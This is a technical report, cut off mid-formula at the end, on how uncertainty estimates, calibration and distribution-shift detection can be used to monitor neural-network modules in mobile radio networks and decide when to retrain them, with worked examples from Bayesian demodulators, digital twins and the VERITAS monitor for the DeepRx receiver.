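# Uncertainty signals for monitoring AI models in communication networks and deciding when to retrain them

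## AI models in communication networks and the uncertainty of their predictions

A mobile network connects phones and other devices by radio to base stations, which link them to a core network and the internet. Much of its work is estimation. Receivers infer how the radio channel distorted a signal and which bits the sender transmitted, and operators forecast how much traffic a cell will carry. Engineers have long used hand-derived formulas and rules for these tasks, but they increasingly train neural networks instead. An *AI module* is a trained model that performs one such task inside a network.

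A trained model returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and a bad output has the same form as a good one. Operators therefore need a *run-time monitor*, a process that checks whether a deployed model's outputs are reliable. One signal it could use is the model's *predictive uncertainty*, which is how uncertain an output is, expressed as a probability, a variance or a set of possible answers.

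### Where the modules sit and how fast they act

*Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes models by where they run. A model in the device must meet the receiver's processing or reporting deadline, and a model in the base station must meet the deadline for scheduling, which assigns radio resources to users. Some functions need a model at each end. For example, a model in the device compresses the device's measurement of the channel, and a paired model in the base station decompresses it. *Position Paper* (Kontes, Michalopoulos et al., 2025) lists other functions that 3GPP, the mobile network standards body, has studied: predicting how the channel will change, choosing the beam (the direction in which the base station focuses its signal) and locating the device.

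Other modules run on controllers above the base station. O-RAN, an open architecture for the radio access network (the part of the network that contains the base stations), lets AI modules from independent suppliers run as applications on two kinds of controller. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two divide the work. The non-real-time controller hosts "rApps", which use measurements from many cells to train models and set policies over seconds or longer. The near-real-time controller hosts "xApps", which act within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, for example to pick the cell that should take over a moving user. The base station still schedules every slot, which lasts a millisecond or less in 5G. Researchers have proposed "dApps" that would run inside the base station and act in under 10 milliseconds, but O-RAN's specifications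 do not yet include them as a regular control tier (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, 2026). The 5G core has had its own data analytics function since 3GPP adopted one in 2017.

These deadlines limit what a monitor can do. An rApp has ample time to run a model five times and check whether the results agree, but a scheduler that must decide in every slot may not.

### Why errors go unseen

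A receiver has no access to the transmitted bits, so it demodulates the signal to recover them, turning received samples back into symbols and bits. Networks attach a checksum to each block of data to show, after decoding, whether the whole block arrived intact. But a failed checksum does not show which module caused the failure, or whether the signal was too weak for any method. The receiver also has no access to the true channel, only to noisy measurements of it from *pilots*, known symbols that the sender transmits for this purpose.

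For other functions, the true value is available, but not where the model runs. Kontes and colleagues point out that checking a positioning model in a phone requires the phone's true position from the network, while checking a beam-selection model in the base station requires measurements from the phone. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) notes that the network must set aside measurement resources for comparison with ground truth. Those resources could otherwise carry data. Traffic forecasts are easy to check because the true figure arrives when the forecast period ends, but by then the operator has already acted on the forecast.

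Current practice does little to close this gap. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, call it a "best-effort train-and-deploy paradigm", in which a controller selects an application, often a black box from another company, on the assumption that the application's training data resemble present conditions.

Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation*, argued that a module should supply a measure of how reliable each of its decisions is. Other parts of the network could then use the measure to combine several models or to decide when to retrain one. They noted that conventional training is bad at producing such measures because it typically yields overconfident models, so they proposed Bayesian learning for demodulators.

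### Four ways to obtain predictive uncertainty

The model's own output probabilities provide an estimate of uncertainty without extra computation. A neural network classifier ends in a softmax function, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to one. For example, a demodulator for a 16-symbol alphabet produces sixteen probabilities for each received sample, and the largest is its *confidence*. However, these probabilities come from a single set of weights. With little training data, many other sets of weights would have fitted the data equally well, and the output does not reflect those alternatives.

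Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step of training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and passing the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time. The mean of the results serves as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data, because the thinned networks remain similar to one another.

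An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several models trained for the same task. In deep ensembles, introduced in 2017, the members differ only in their random starting weights, and five members are common. Separately trained networks reach different solutions, so they tend to disagree where the training data did not determine the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that the ensembles' advantage shrinks once the single models have well-adjusted confidence. Five members also require five times the computation and memory of a single model.

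Bayesian learning replaces the single set of weights w with a probability distribution over weights given the data D, and averages the predictions over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. A common approximation gives each weight its own normal distribution and draws, say, a hundred sets of weights at run time, which takes a hundred times as much computation as running one network. Such approximations usually cluster around one solution and miss the others, which is the usual explanation for why they perform worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks.

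### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A prediction can be uncertain because of noise in the data (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because of what the model has not learned (*epistemic* uncertainty). More training data could reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty is more relevant to a monitor that has to decide about retraining.

With several models, or several draws of the weights, a standard calculation separates the two. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities from M models for the same input, and p̄ their average. Then

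H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, represents the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which measures how much the answer depends on which model is used.

Suppose a received sample could be either of two symbols, and two models assess it:

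| Probabilities from the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row. Where both models output 50/50, both place the sample midway between the symbols, and further training would change nothing. Where one outputs 90/10 and the other 10/90, the models make opposite predictions with high confidence, so at least one has learned something wrong. A single model cannot show this disagreement because the epistemic term is always zero when M = 1. For numerical outputs such as a channel estimate, the aleatoric uncertainty is the mean of the models' variances, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of their means.

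The last row of the table shows a known weakness of the formula. The two models prefer different symbols, yet the formula gives almost no epistemic uncertainty because both predictions are diffuse. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to nearly random performance once the data contained appreciable noise. Radio signals always contain such noise, so this is a serious concern for networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that part of the mutual information can remain however much of the same sort of data the model gets, and shrink only with a different sort. Retraining on more of the usual measurements could therefore leave epistemic uncertainty as high as before. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between epistemic and aleatoric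 uncertainty depends on the chosen model and its inputs. For example, a receiver with four antennas may be able to predict perfectly what a receiver with one antenna treats as noise.

### Calibration

*Calibration* means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Raina, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with the example of a user who can tolerate one failed transmission in a hundred. The user accepts a channel if the model's predicted probability of failure is below 0.01 and otherwise looks for another. This procedure works only if channels with a predicted failure probability of 0.01 actually fail one time in a hundred.

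The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts N decisions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence with the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions n_m:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

If a model makes 1,000 decisions at 90% confidence and 900 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. If only 700 are right, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, and the model is overconfident. If this overconfident model makes another 1,000 decisions at 60% confidence and 600 are right, the ECE over all 2,000 decisions falls to 0.10, although the model is still just as overconfident in its decisions at 90%.

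An ECE of zero can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 decisions at 90% confidence come from users with a strong signal, and all are right, while the other 500 come from users with a weak signal, and 400 are right. In total, 900 are right, so the ECE is zero. If only the users with a weak signal remain the next day, the same model at the same 90% confidence is right 80% of the time. Calibration therefore depends on the mix of data as well as the model, and it can be lost when the mix changes. The width of the bins matters too. Ten equal bins put predicted failure rates of 1% and 9% in the same bin, which is useless to a user who needs 1%, so Raina and colleagues favour bins on a logarithmic scale.

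Engineers can repair poor calibration after training. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. It takes very little computation and works well on data like the held-out set, but the model can still assign high confidence to wrong predictions once conditions change. Another problem for radio standards is that the same confidence value may mean different things in different vendors' models. Lin notes that 3GPP has not defined a common meaning, and proposes one that outsiders could test statistically, regardless of how a model computes its confidence.

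### Ranking bad outputs above good ones

Monitoring may also require ranking outputs by uncertainty, so that bad ones are rated more uncertain than good ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

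A model can be calibrated but unable to rank its right outputs above its wrong ones. If it gives every output 90% confidence and 90% of the outputs are right, its ECE is zero, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out for such flat profiles. However, its AUROC is 0.5, so the monitor cannot use the confidences to tell which tenth of the outputs is wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example of the reverse case, with three answers that have confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, of which the first two are right. Both right answers rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.23 when each answer has its own bin.

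Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on what the network does with the signal. An operator with the capacity to double-check 5% of outputs needs good ranking and can ignore the absolute numbers. The user with the one-in-a-hundred limit needs calibration. Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. Recalibration that adjusts confidence values without reordering them leaves the AUROC unchanged, so improving a poor ranking requires a better model or a different signal. Similarly, Raina and colleagues prove that recalibrating the predictor for their channel-choosing user cannot lower the smallest failure probability the system can reach, because recalibration adds no information about the future channel.

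### Shifts, harmful and benign

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on, and *drift* is a shift that develops over time in a deployed system. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer stays the same, as when a new railway line fills a cell with fast-moving users. In a concept shift, that relation changes. For example, a new transmitter might distort its signal differently, so that a received sample that used to represent one symbol now represents its neighbour. In a label shift, how common each answer is changes, as when the proportions of video and voice traffic change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical distinction between changes in the world and faults in the pipeline that delivers the data. If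 a counter starts reporting in different units, the remedy is to repair the counter, because retraining on its output would build the fault into the model.

Only some shifts do damage. A *harmful* shift raises the model's error and a *benign* one does not. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make this precise. Let R₀ be the model's expected loss under nominal conditions and R̄_t its average expected loss over the first t steps of deployment. The shift is harmful if at some time

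R̄_t > R₀ + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. The running average makes the criterion slow to react late in a deployment. With a nominal error of 2% and a tolerance of one percentage point, a model that runs at 2% for 900 steps and then jumps to 20% crosses the line only after another 53 steps.

Many monitors check whether inputs differ from the training data, which is easier than checking whether predictions are wrong. This is called *out-of-distribution detection*, and it can cause false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes four data sets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which five standard detectors distinguished new data from old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. On all four, the loss of accuracy stayed below the study's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. These data sets do not come from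 communication networks, but the same problem can occur there because a detector that uses only inputs does not measure the model's error.

The opposite failure, in which the error grows but the monitor detects nothing, is worse. In a pure concept shift, the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so no test on the inputs can detect the shift. A fixed model computes its uncertainty from the input alone, so the distribution of its uncertainty also stays the same while the error grows. Detecting such a shift requires some information about the true values, which can come from pilots, late measurements or a drop in a *key performance indicator* (KPI), a measured quantity such as throughput, delay or error rate. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about monitors that use no true labels, whose guarantees against false alarms rest on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard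 to check. The researchers' own method uses a small supply of true labels to correct a larger supply of machine-made ones.

### What an operator can do about it

The mildest response to a warning is to keep the model and continue monitoring, which is right if the shift is benign. If several models are available, the network can average their outputs, perhaps giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. It can also switch to another trained model, such as one built for fast-moving users. *Fallback* replaces the model's output with that of a simpler, better understood method. Safety engineers have long used this pattern, called Simplex, in which a simple controller runs alongside an advanced one and takes over when something looks unsafe (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*). The operator can also retrain the model, and the rule that turns a monitoring signal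 into that decision is the *retraining trigger*. Of these responses, only retraining gives a model new knowledge, but it requires fresh data, usually with true answers attached, so a network will often need a fallback in the meantime.

Most of this list is already in the standards process. According to *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026), the 3GPP work item for Release 19 calls for model selection, activation, deactivation, switching, fallback and performance monitoring. The work item sets no limit on how long a corrective action may take.

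Kumar simulated how delay affects the fallback from a new controller to a trusted one. In a simplified control loop, conditions change just as the new controller takes over, and performance is measured by the accumulated shortfall in service, averaged over 150 candidate controllers. The shortfall was 47.0 when the new controller took over at once and stayed in charge. It fell to 20.5 when the old controller was restored after a KPI crossed a threshold, and to 7.6 with a gradual blend of the two that backed off at signs of instability. When the corrective commands arrived five control steps late, the shortfall was 46.3 with the threshold rule, nearly as bad as doing nothing, and 35.0 with the blend. The steps do not correspond to milliseconds in any real network, so these figures don't show how quickly a real fallback must happen. They do show that a monitoring signal needs speed as well as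 calibration and ranking, because an uncertainty estimate that takes many forward passes, or a statistic that needs hundreds of samples, uses up the time in which a fallback would still help.

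## A demodulator that averages many neural networks

Demodulation is a hard test of predictive uncertainty because a receiver must adapt to each new channel with very little data. In the system that Cohen and colleagues simulated, the sender uses 16-QAM, a square grid of 16 symbols that each represent four bits. The transmitter distorts the grid through I/Q imbalance, a hardware fault in which the amplitudes of the signal's two components are off by up to 15% and their phase by up to 15 degrees. The radio channel then scales and rotates the grid and adds noise. These conditions stay fixed within a frame, a block of symbols sent together, and change from one frame to the next. For each new frame, the receiver adapts a neural network to eight pilot symbols, then uses it to demodulate 4,000 data symbols.

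The network's probabilities matter as well as its best guesses, because the decoder that follows gives more weight to symbols with higher confidence when it uses an error-correcting code to recover the message.

### Why a single network is overconfident

The network has two inputs (the real and imaginary parts of a received sample), hidden layers of 10, 30 and 30 units, and 16 outputs. That makes about 1,800 adjustable weights. Conventional training chooses the weights w that minimise the log-loss on the N pilots,

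L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | yᵢ, w),

where xᵢ is the symbol sent and yᵢ the sample received.

Eight pilots cannot determine 1,800 weights, so training returns one of many settings that fit the pilots. The loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the correct symbols approach 1, so training continues to raise the network's confidence even after it classifies every pilot correctly. The trained network therefore has sharp boundaries between symbols where the pilots gave almost no information.

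### A distribution over weights

Bayesian learning retains the alternatives by computing a distribution over weights, called the posterior. Variational inference approximates the posterior by searching a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. Cohen and colleagues gave each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, so training has to set about 3,600 numbers. It minimises the *free energy*

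F(q) = N · E_q[L(w)] + KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is the total log-loss on the pilots, averaged over weights drawn from the candidate distribution q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p, the distribution assumed before the pilots arrive. If q could be any distribution, minimizing the objective would give the exact posterior.

The second term keeps the distribution from narrowing without evidence. Suppose the prior for one weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8 to the divergence, so it lowers the free energy only if it reduces the pilots' total loss by more than that. A weight that barely affects the eight pilots therefore keeps most of its spread, which carries over into the predictions. In the demodulation experiments, however, the researchers multiplied the divergence by 0.1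 to give the pilots more influence, so the same narrowing added only about 0.18 to the free energy. The reported uncertainty thus depends partly on a factor that the researchers chose.

### What earlier frames contribute

A generic prior contains no information about demodulation. *Meta-learning* fits the prior to earlier frames, so that a few pilots are enough to adapt to a new one. Each round of this training works as follows:

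1. Take a random batch of 16 earlier frames.
2. For each frame, start from the current prior and take two gradient steps on the free energy, using four pilots.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted networks on 3,000 other known symbols from the same frame.
4. Adjust the prior to reduce that loss.

After 200 rounds, the prior captures what good demodulators for different frames have in common, which probably includes the square grid of symbols. For a new frame, the receiver starts from this prior and takes 200 gradient steps on the eight pilots. Only new frames can use so few pilots, since learning the prior takes thousands of known symbols from each earlier frame. In practice, these would have to come from a simulator or from long training transmissions.

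### Combining the sampled networks

At run time, the receiver draws 100 sets of weights from the adapted distribution, passes each received sample through all 100 networks and averages their probabilities. A smaller example with four networks and three candidate symbols shows the effect:

| | Symbol A | Symbol B | Symbol C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Network 2 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
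| Network 3 | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Network 4 | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| Average | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

Any one of these networks would give its prediction 96% confidence. The average prediction is still A, but at 49%, so the decoder relies little on the symbol and a monitor can flag it. A majority vote would also choose A but would discard the low confidence. Averaging the networks' weights instead of their predictions would produce a single network, with no disagreement to measure.

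The confidence of the average cannot exceed the average confidence of the members. Averaging therefore corrects overconfidence, but it would make underconfidence worse. It also cannot correct an error that all the members share. If all four networks gave the wrong symbol a probability of 96%, so would the average. Equal weighting makes sense here because the sampling already favours network weights that fit the pilots. An operator who combines models from several suppliers has no such assurance and must decide how much weight to give each model.

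### Error rate, calibration and cost

Cohen and colleagues tested the demodulators on 50 new frames at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, where the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise. Conventional training could not bring the symbol error rate below 0.5, because the eight pilots gave the network examples of only eight of the 16 symbols. The conventionally trained network did worse than a standard receiver that estimates the channel with a linear formula and ignores the I/Q imbalance. Meta-learning beat both, whether it produced a single network or, in the Bayesian version, a distribution over networks. The Bayesian version had a slightly lower error rate.

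The main benefit of the Bayesian version was better calibration. After meta-learning from 16 earlier frames, the single network was generally overconfident, while the ensemble's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ensemble also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). But the ECE rose with the number of earlier frames, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to those frames. They suggest checking performance on pilots to decide when to stop meta-learning.

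This calibration takes a lot of computation. One network needs about 1,700 multiplications per received sample, so 100 networks need 170,000, or 680 million for a frame of 4,000 symbols. Running the networks in parallel saves time but not energy.

The experiments also do not test the demodulator under distribution shift. The test frames came from the same distribution of channels and hardware faults as the earlier frames, so the good calibration was shown only for new frames from that distribution. A transmitter with a phase error of 30 degrees would lie outside the meta-training data. The learned prior might then lead all 100 networks to the same wrong answer, and the demodulator would report high confidence because they agreed.

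### Choosing the next channel to simulate

A receiver's designers can reduce this risk by meta-training on a wider range of channels, but simulating every channel is costly. Cohen and colleagues use the distributions over weights to choose which one to simulate next. After t frames, they score each possible weight setting by

s(w) = −log[(1/t) Σ q_τ(w)],

where q_τ is the distribution learned for frame τ. The score is high for weights that are improbable under all the distributions so far. The algorithm finds the weights with the highest score, works out which channel would suit them best, and generates the next training frame from that channel.

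They tested this on equalisation, in which the receiver undoes the channel's distortion and estimates the transmitted value. The sender used a four-symbol alphabet and the receiver had two antennas. The first three frames were random, and the algorithm chose the rest. On average over 100 channel states, the algorithm needed far fewer frames than random selection to reach a given error. However, the equaliser had only two weights, and a simple formula gave the matching channel. Both searches are much harder for a network with 1,800 weights. The score also measures novelty in the weights rather than expected error, so it can favour unusual channels that few users will encounter.

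### Calibrated outputs inside a receiver

Cohen and colleagues left the effect of better calibration on the decoder to future work. Raviv, Park and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning*, for a base station with four antennas that receives signals from four users at once. Their detector separates the users' signals by repeatedly cancelling interference. In each of three rounds, a small network for each user estimates that user's symbol from the received signal and the previous round's probabilities for the other users' symbols. An overconfident mistake about one user can therefore corrupt the estimates for the other three.

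Conventional Bayesian learning averages only the final outputs of such a detector, so the probabilities passed between rounds can remain overconfident. Raviv and colleagues apply averaging to every network in every round, and they train the rounds in order so that each is trained on calibrated inputs. They use Monte Carlo dropout with five passes per network in the detector and three in the decoder, far fewer than the 100 networks of the demodulator.

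In one experiment with a single round of interference cancellation, the Bayesian and conventional detectors had nearly the same symbol error rate, but the Bayesian detector had a lower ECE. Each passed its output to the same kind of conventionally trained decoder, and the Bayesian detector led to fewer bit errors after decoding. Since the hard decisions were about equally accurate, the improvement came from its better-calibrated probabilities.

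With three rounds, better calibration also reduced the detector's own errors. For an eight-symbol alphabet on a fixed linear channel, the modular detector reached the same symbol error rate as the conventional one at a signal-to-noise ratio up to 1 decibel lower. Bayesian learning that averaged only the final outputs did worse than conventional training on this channel but better on a non-linear one. In a simulated indoor environment with moving users, modular Bayesian detection and decoding each gave a gain of up to 0.8 decibels. The combined 1.6 decibels correspond to about 30% less transmit power for the same bit error rate.

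The advantage grew as the signal became stronger. Averaging addresses the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having few pilots, and this uncertainty matters more once channel noise no longer causes most of the errors.

### A digital twin made of many models

The same approach works at the level of a whole network. A *digital twin* is a software model of a network that engineers use to test controllers and watch for faults. If the twin is a single model fitted to little data, a controller trained on it can exploit its errors and then fail in the real network. *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection* (Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2022) therefore describes a twin that maintains a distribution over models. Weather forecasters routinely combine models in this way, as a research group at King's College London notes.

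The simulated network has four sensors that share one channel to a base station. A packet sent alone always arrives. When two are sent at once, one is usually lost, and when three or more are sent at once, all are lost. The digital twin has to learn how often the sensors produce packets and how many get through. These quantities take few values, so the twin can compute the exact posterior by counting events, without a variational approximation. With ten time steps of data, a controller trained on the distribution of models achieved 20% more throughput than one trained on a single best-fitting model. The two performed about equally well when data was plentiful.

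To detect faults, the twin computes how probable each of its models makes the latest observations. It then uses the variance of the log-probabilities across models as an anomaly score, on the reasoning that models fitted to the same data should disagree most about events unlike that data. Ruah and colleagues disconnected one sensor and set the alarm threshold to catch 75% of the anomalous cases:

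| Time steps of training data | False alarms, many models | False alarms, single model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 34% |
| 50 | 15% | 21% |

Disagreement performed better than the single model's probability, but adding data helped more than changing the method. Even in the best result, about one normal case in seven triggers an alarm, which is too many for an operator to act on every alarm.

Disagreement was more useful for deciding what data to collect. The researchers rewarded the sensors for transmission patterns with high mutual information between the next event and the choice of model, which is the epistemic term that the entropy calculation isolates. Each round of collection lasted five time steps. The first brought little benefit, because models without data disagree about almost everything. After the second, a controller trained on the chosen data achieved 18.5% more throughput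 than one trained on random data.

These results come from favourable conditions that aren't guaranteed in real networks. Ruah and colleagues gave the twin the correct rules for the packet queues and the correct grouping of the sensors, and the simulated network's true behaviour was among the possibilities the twin considered.

### When no model in the family is right

The main objection to Bayesian uncertainty is that it assumes the model family contains a correct model. Averaging over models captures uncertainty about which one is correct, but not about whether any of them is. If none is, the model is *misspecified*. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, point out that even exact Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only for a well-specified model. They expect misspecification to be common in communication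 systems, where devices run small networks and data for a particular configuration are scarce.

*Robust Bayesian learning for reliable wireless AI* (Zecchin, Park and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a channel gain whose distribution has two peaks, as could happen if an obstacle sometimes blocks the signal. Suppose an engineer models the gain as a single bell curve of fixed width with an unknown centre. As data accumulate, the posterior for the centre narrows around the overall average, which lies between the peaks, where the gain rarely falls. The sampled models then agree, so epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero even though the prediction is still wrong. A monitor that relies on disagreement would report that the model has become more reliable.

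The demodulators and receivers face the same risk. A variational approximation adds another source of error, because independent normal distributions for the weights cannot represent every shape of posterior. Raviv and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prior or a wrong model of the data could cancel the benefits of their method. In the conformal prediction study, Cohen and colleagues found that probabilities from both Bayesian and conventional learning were often poorly calibrated in practice.

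### Robust Bayesian learning

Zecchin and colleagues respond by changing the free energy. The standard version uses the average of the sampled models' losses. Suppose two models give the transmitted symbol probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, or 1.74 on average. The robust version instead averages the probabilities first, which gives 0.5 and a loss of 1 bit. The standard objective thus pushes all the models towards one compromise, while the robust objective allows them to specialise. In the channel gain example, some models can then fit each peak, and their average can represent a distribution that no single model could.

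The second change limits the effect of corrupted training data, such as samples hit by interference. It replaces the logarithm in the loss with

log_t(p) = (p^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t), with t between 0 and 1.

The ordinary log-loss grows without limit as the probability of an observed value approaches zero, so a few corrupted samples can dominate training. The new loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − t), which is 2 for t = 0.5. As t tends to 1, the new loss approaches the ordinary log-loss.

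Zecchin and colleagues applied the method to modulation classification, in which a receiver identifies the symbol alphabet of an unknown signal. They also applied it to localisation, which estimates a device's position from radio measurements, and to channel modelling, which generates artificial channels that resemble measured ones. Cohen and colleagues write in the conformal prediction study that robust Bayesian methods have partly addressed misspecification in experiments. The designer must still choose the value of t and how many models to average in the loss, and the methods do not formally guarantee calibration when the model is misspecified.

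Recent work has not removed this limitation. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats model mismatch, scarce data and distribution shift as problems that wireless systems must be designed to withstand, and reviews robust training alongside older statistical methods. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Bayesian and ensemble methods still depend on the assumed model family and the training procedure, and can be poorly calibrated if the family is wrong. The paper derives its guarantees from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a model's probabilities into sets of possible answers. This works with any model, including an average of many networks.

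## A neural receiver checked against a conventional one

A base station with a neural receiver can run a conventional receiver on the same signal and compare their outputs. The conventional receiver estimates the channel from the pilots with a fixed formula, so it doesn't rely on training data that could go out of date. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) uses this idea to monitor DeepRx, a neural receiver for 5G, at run time. A small neural network first checks for changes in radio conditions. If it detects one, the monitor starts a conventional receiver alongside DeepRx and compares the two receivers' bit probabilities to determine whether to retrain DeepRx.

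### Where DeepRx fails

A conventional receiver estimates the channel at the pilots, interpolates between them, undoes the distortion and converts the result into bits. *DeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen, 2020) replaced all these steps with one convolutional network. The network takes in everything received during 14 successive symbols, along with the pilots, and outputs a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each bit, which is the logarithm of the odds that the bit is 0 rather than 1. The further the LLR is from zero, the higher the receiver's confidence in that bit. Honkala and colleagues trained the network on six standard channel models and tested it on four others. It needed about 2 decibels less signal than a conventional receiver to reach the same error rate after decoding.

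Soltani and colleagues trained the neural receiver much more narrowly, to find out where it fails. They varied the channel profile (a standard pattern of signal paths), the transmitter's speed and the delay spread, which measures how spread out in time a signal's echoes arrive. All their data came from Sionna, a radio link simulator. They used a 16-symbol alphabet and 11 signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 decibels, and counted bit errors before any error correction.

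| DeepRx trained on | Worse than the conventional receiver on | Not worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Profile D (line of sight) | Profiles A, B, C (no line of sight) | Profile E (line of sight) |
| Profile A (no line of sight) | None | Profiles B, C, D, E |
| 0–2 m/s | 4 and 20 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 18–20 m/s | None | 1, 16 and 17 m/s |
| 10–80 ns delay spread | 400 ns | 100 and 200 ns |
| 400–500 ns delay spread | None | 10, 50 and 80 ns |

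DeepRx failed only when it was trained in easy conditions and then used in hard ones. At high speed the channel changes faster over time, and with a long delay spread it changes faster across frequencies. A network trained on slow changes has probably not learned to follow fast ones, but one trained on fast changes can also handle slow ones. If a monitor triggered retraining after every change in conditions, half of the retraining in these six experiments would therefore be unnecessary.

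The harmful shifts hurt only users with a stronger signal. DeepRx made more errors than the conventional receiver only above about 12 decibels without line of sight, about 4 decibels at 20 m/s, and about 6 decibels at 400 ns.

Broader training prevents many of these failures. *Adapting to Reality* (2024) found that in over-the-air tests, DeepRx clearly beat conventional receivers after training on diverse simulated channels, while training on single channel models gave mixed results. In *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, Obeed and Jian (2025) trained a similar network on seven simulated channel types, but it still did worse than the conventional receiver on another type. Engineers can also search for conditions that cause failures before deployment. In *ATLAS*, Belgiovine, Pradhan and colleagues varied three parameters using a guided search, which needed 19%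 fewer tests per failure found than a grid search.

### Detecting a change from the pilots

VERITAS first runs out-of-distribution detection on the received pilots, which DeepRx needs anyway. Each input to the monitoring network covers three radio frames, or 30 milliseconds of signal. The network has about 712,000 weights, slightly more than the version of DeepRx it monitors. It turns each input into a list of 256 numbers, or a point in 256-dimensional space.

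Training pulls points from the same radio condition together and pushes others apart. Let a and p be the points for two inputs from one condition, and n the point for an input from another. The loss is

max(‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1, 0),

which is zero once n is farther from a than p is, by at least 1 in squared distance. This requires at least two conditions. For the receiver trained on profile D alone, Soltani and colleagues made up the second one from random noise.

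The known conditions now form clusters, and the monitor tests new inputs against them:

1. Before deployment, it computes the centre of each cluster and the radius that encloses 95% of the cluster's training points.
2. For each new input, it finds the K nearest training points.
3. Each of these neighbours votes "known" if the new point lies within the radius of the neighbour's cluster and no farther from the centre than the neighbour does.
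4. The monitor reports a change only if no neighbour votes "known".

The reported detection rates, meaning the share of inputs from new conditions that the monitor flagged, are 99% for channel profile, 97% for speed and 78% for delay spread. The 99% excludes profile E, which the monitor cannot distinguish from profile D. This is harmless because DeepRx works on both. The 78% applies only to a delay spread of 400 ns with K = 5. At 200 ns the rate was 61%. Soltani and colleagues give 69% for delay spread in their conclusion, which is about the average of the two.

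That setting also produced false alarms on about 20% of inputs with familiar delay spreads. Raising K to 15 cut the false alarm rate to about 5%, but detection at 400 ns fell to 60%. For channel profile and speed, where the clusters lie farther apart, K = 15 reduced false alarms to 3–5% with little loss of detection.

### Comparing bit probabilities without the true bits

After an alarm, both receivers process the same frames. The comparator converts each LLR into the probability that the bit is 1,

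P = 1 / (1 + e^LLR),

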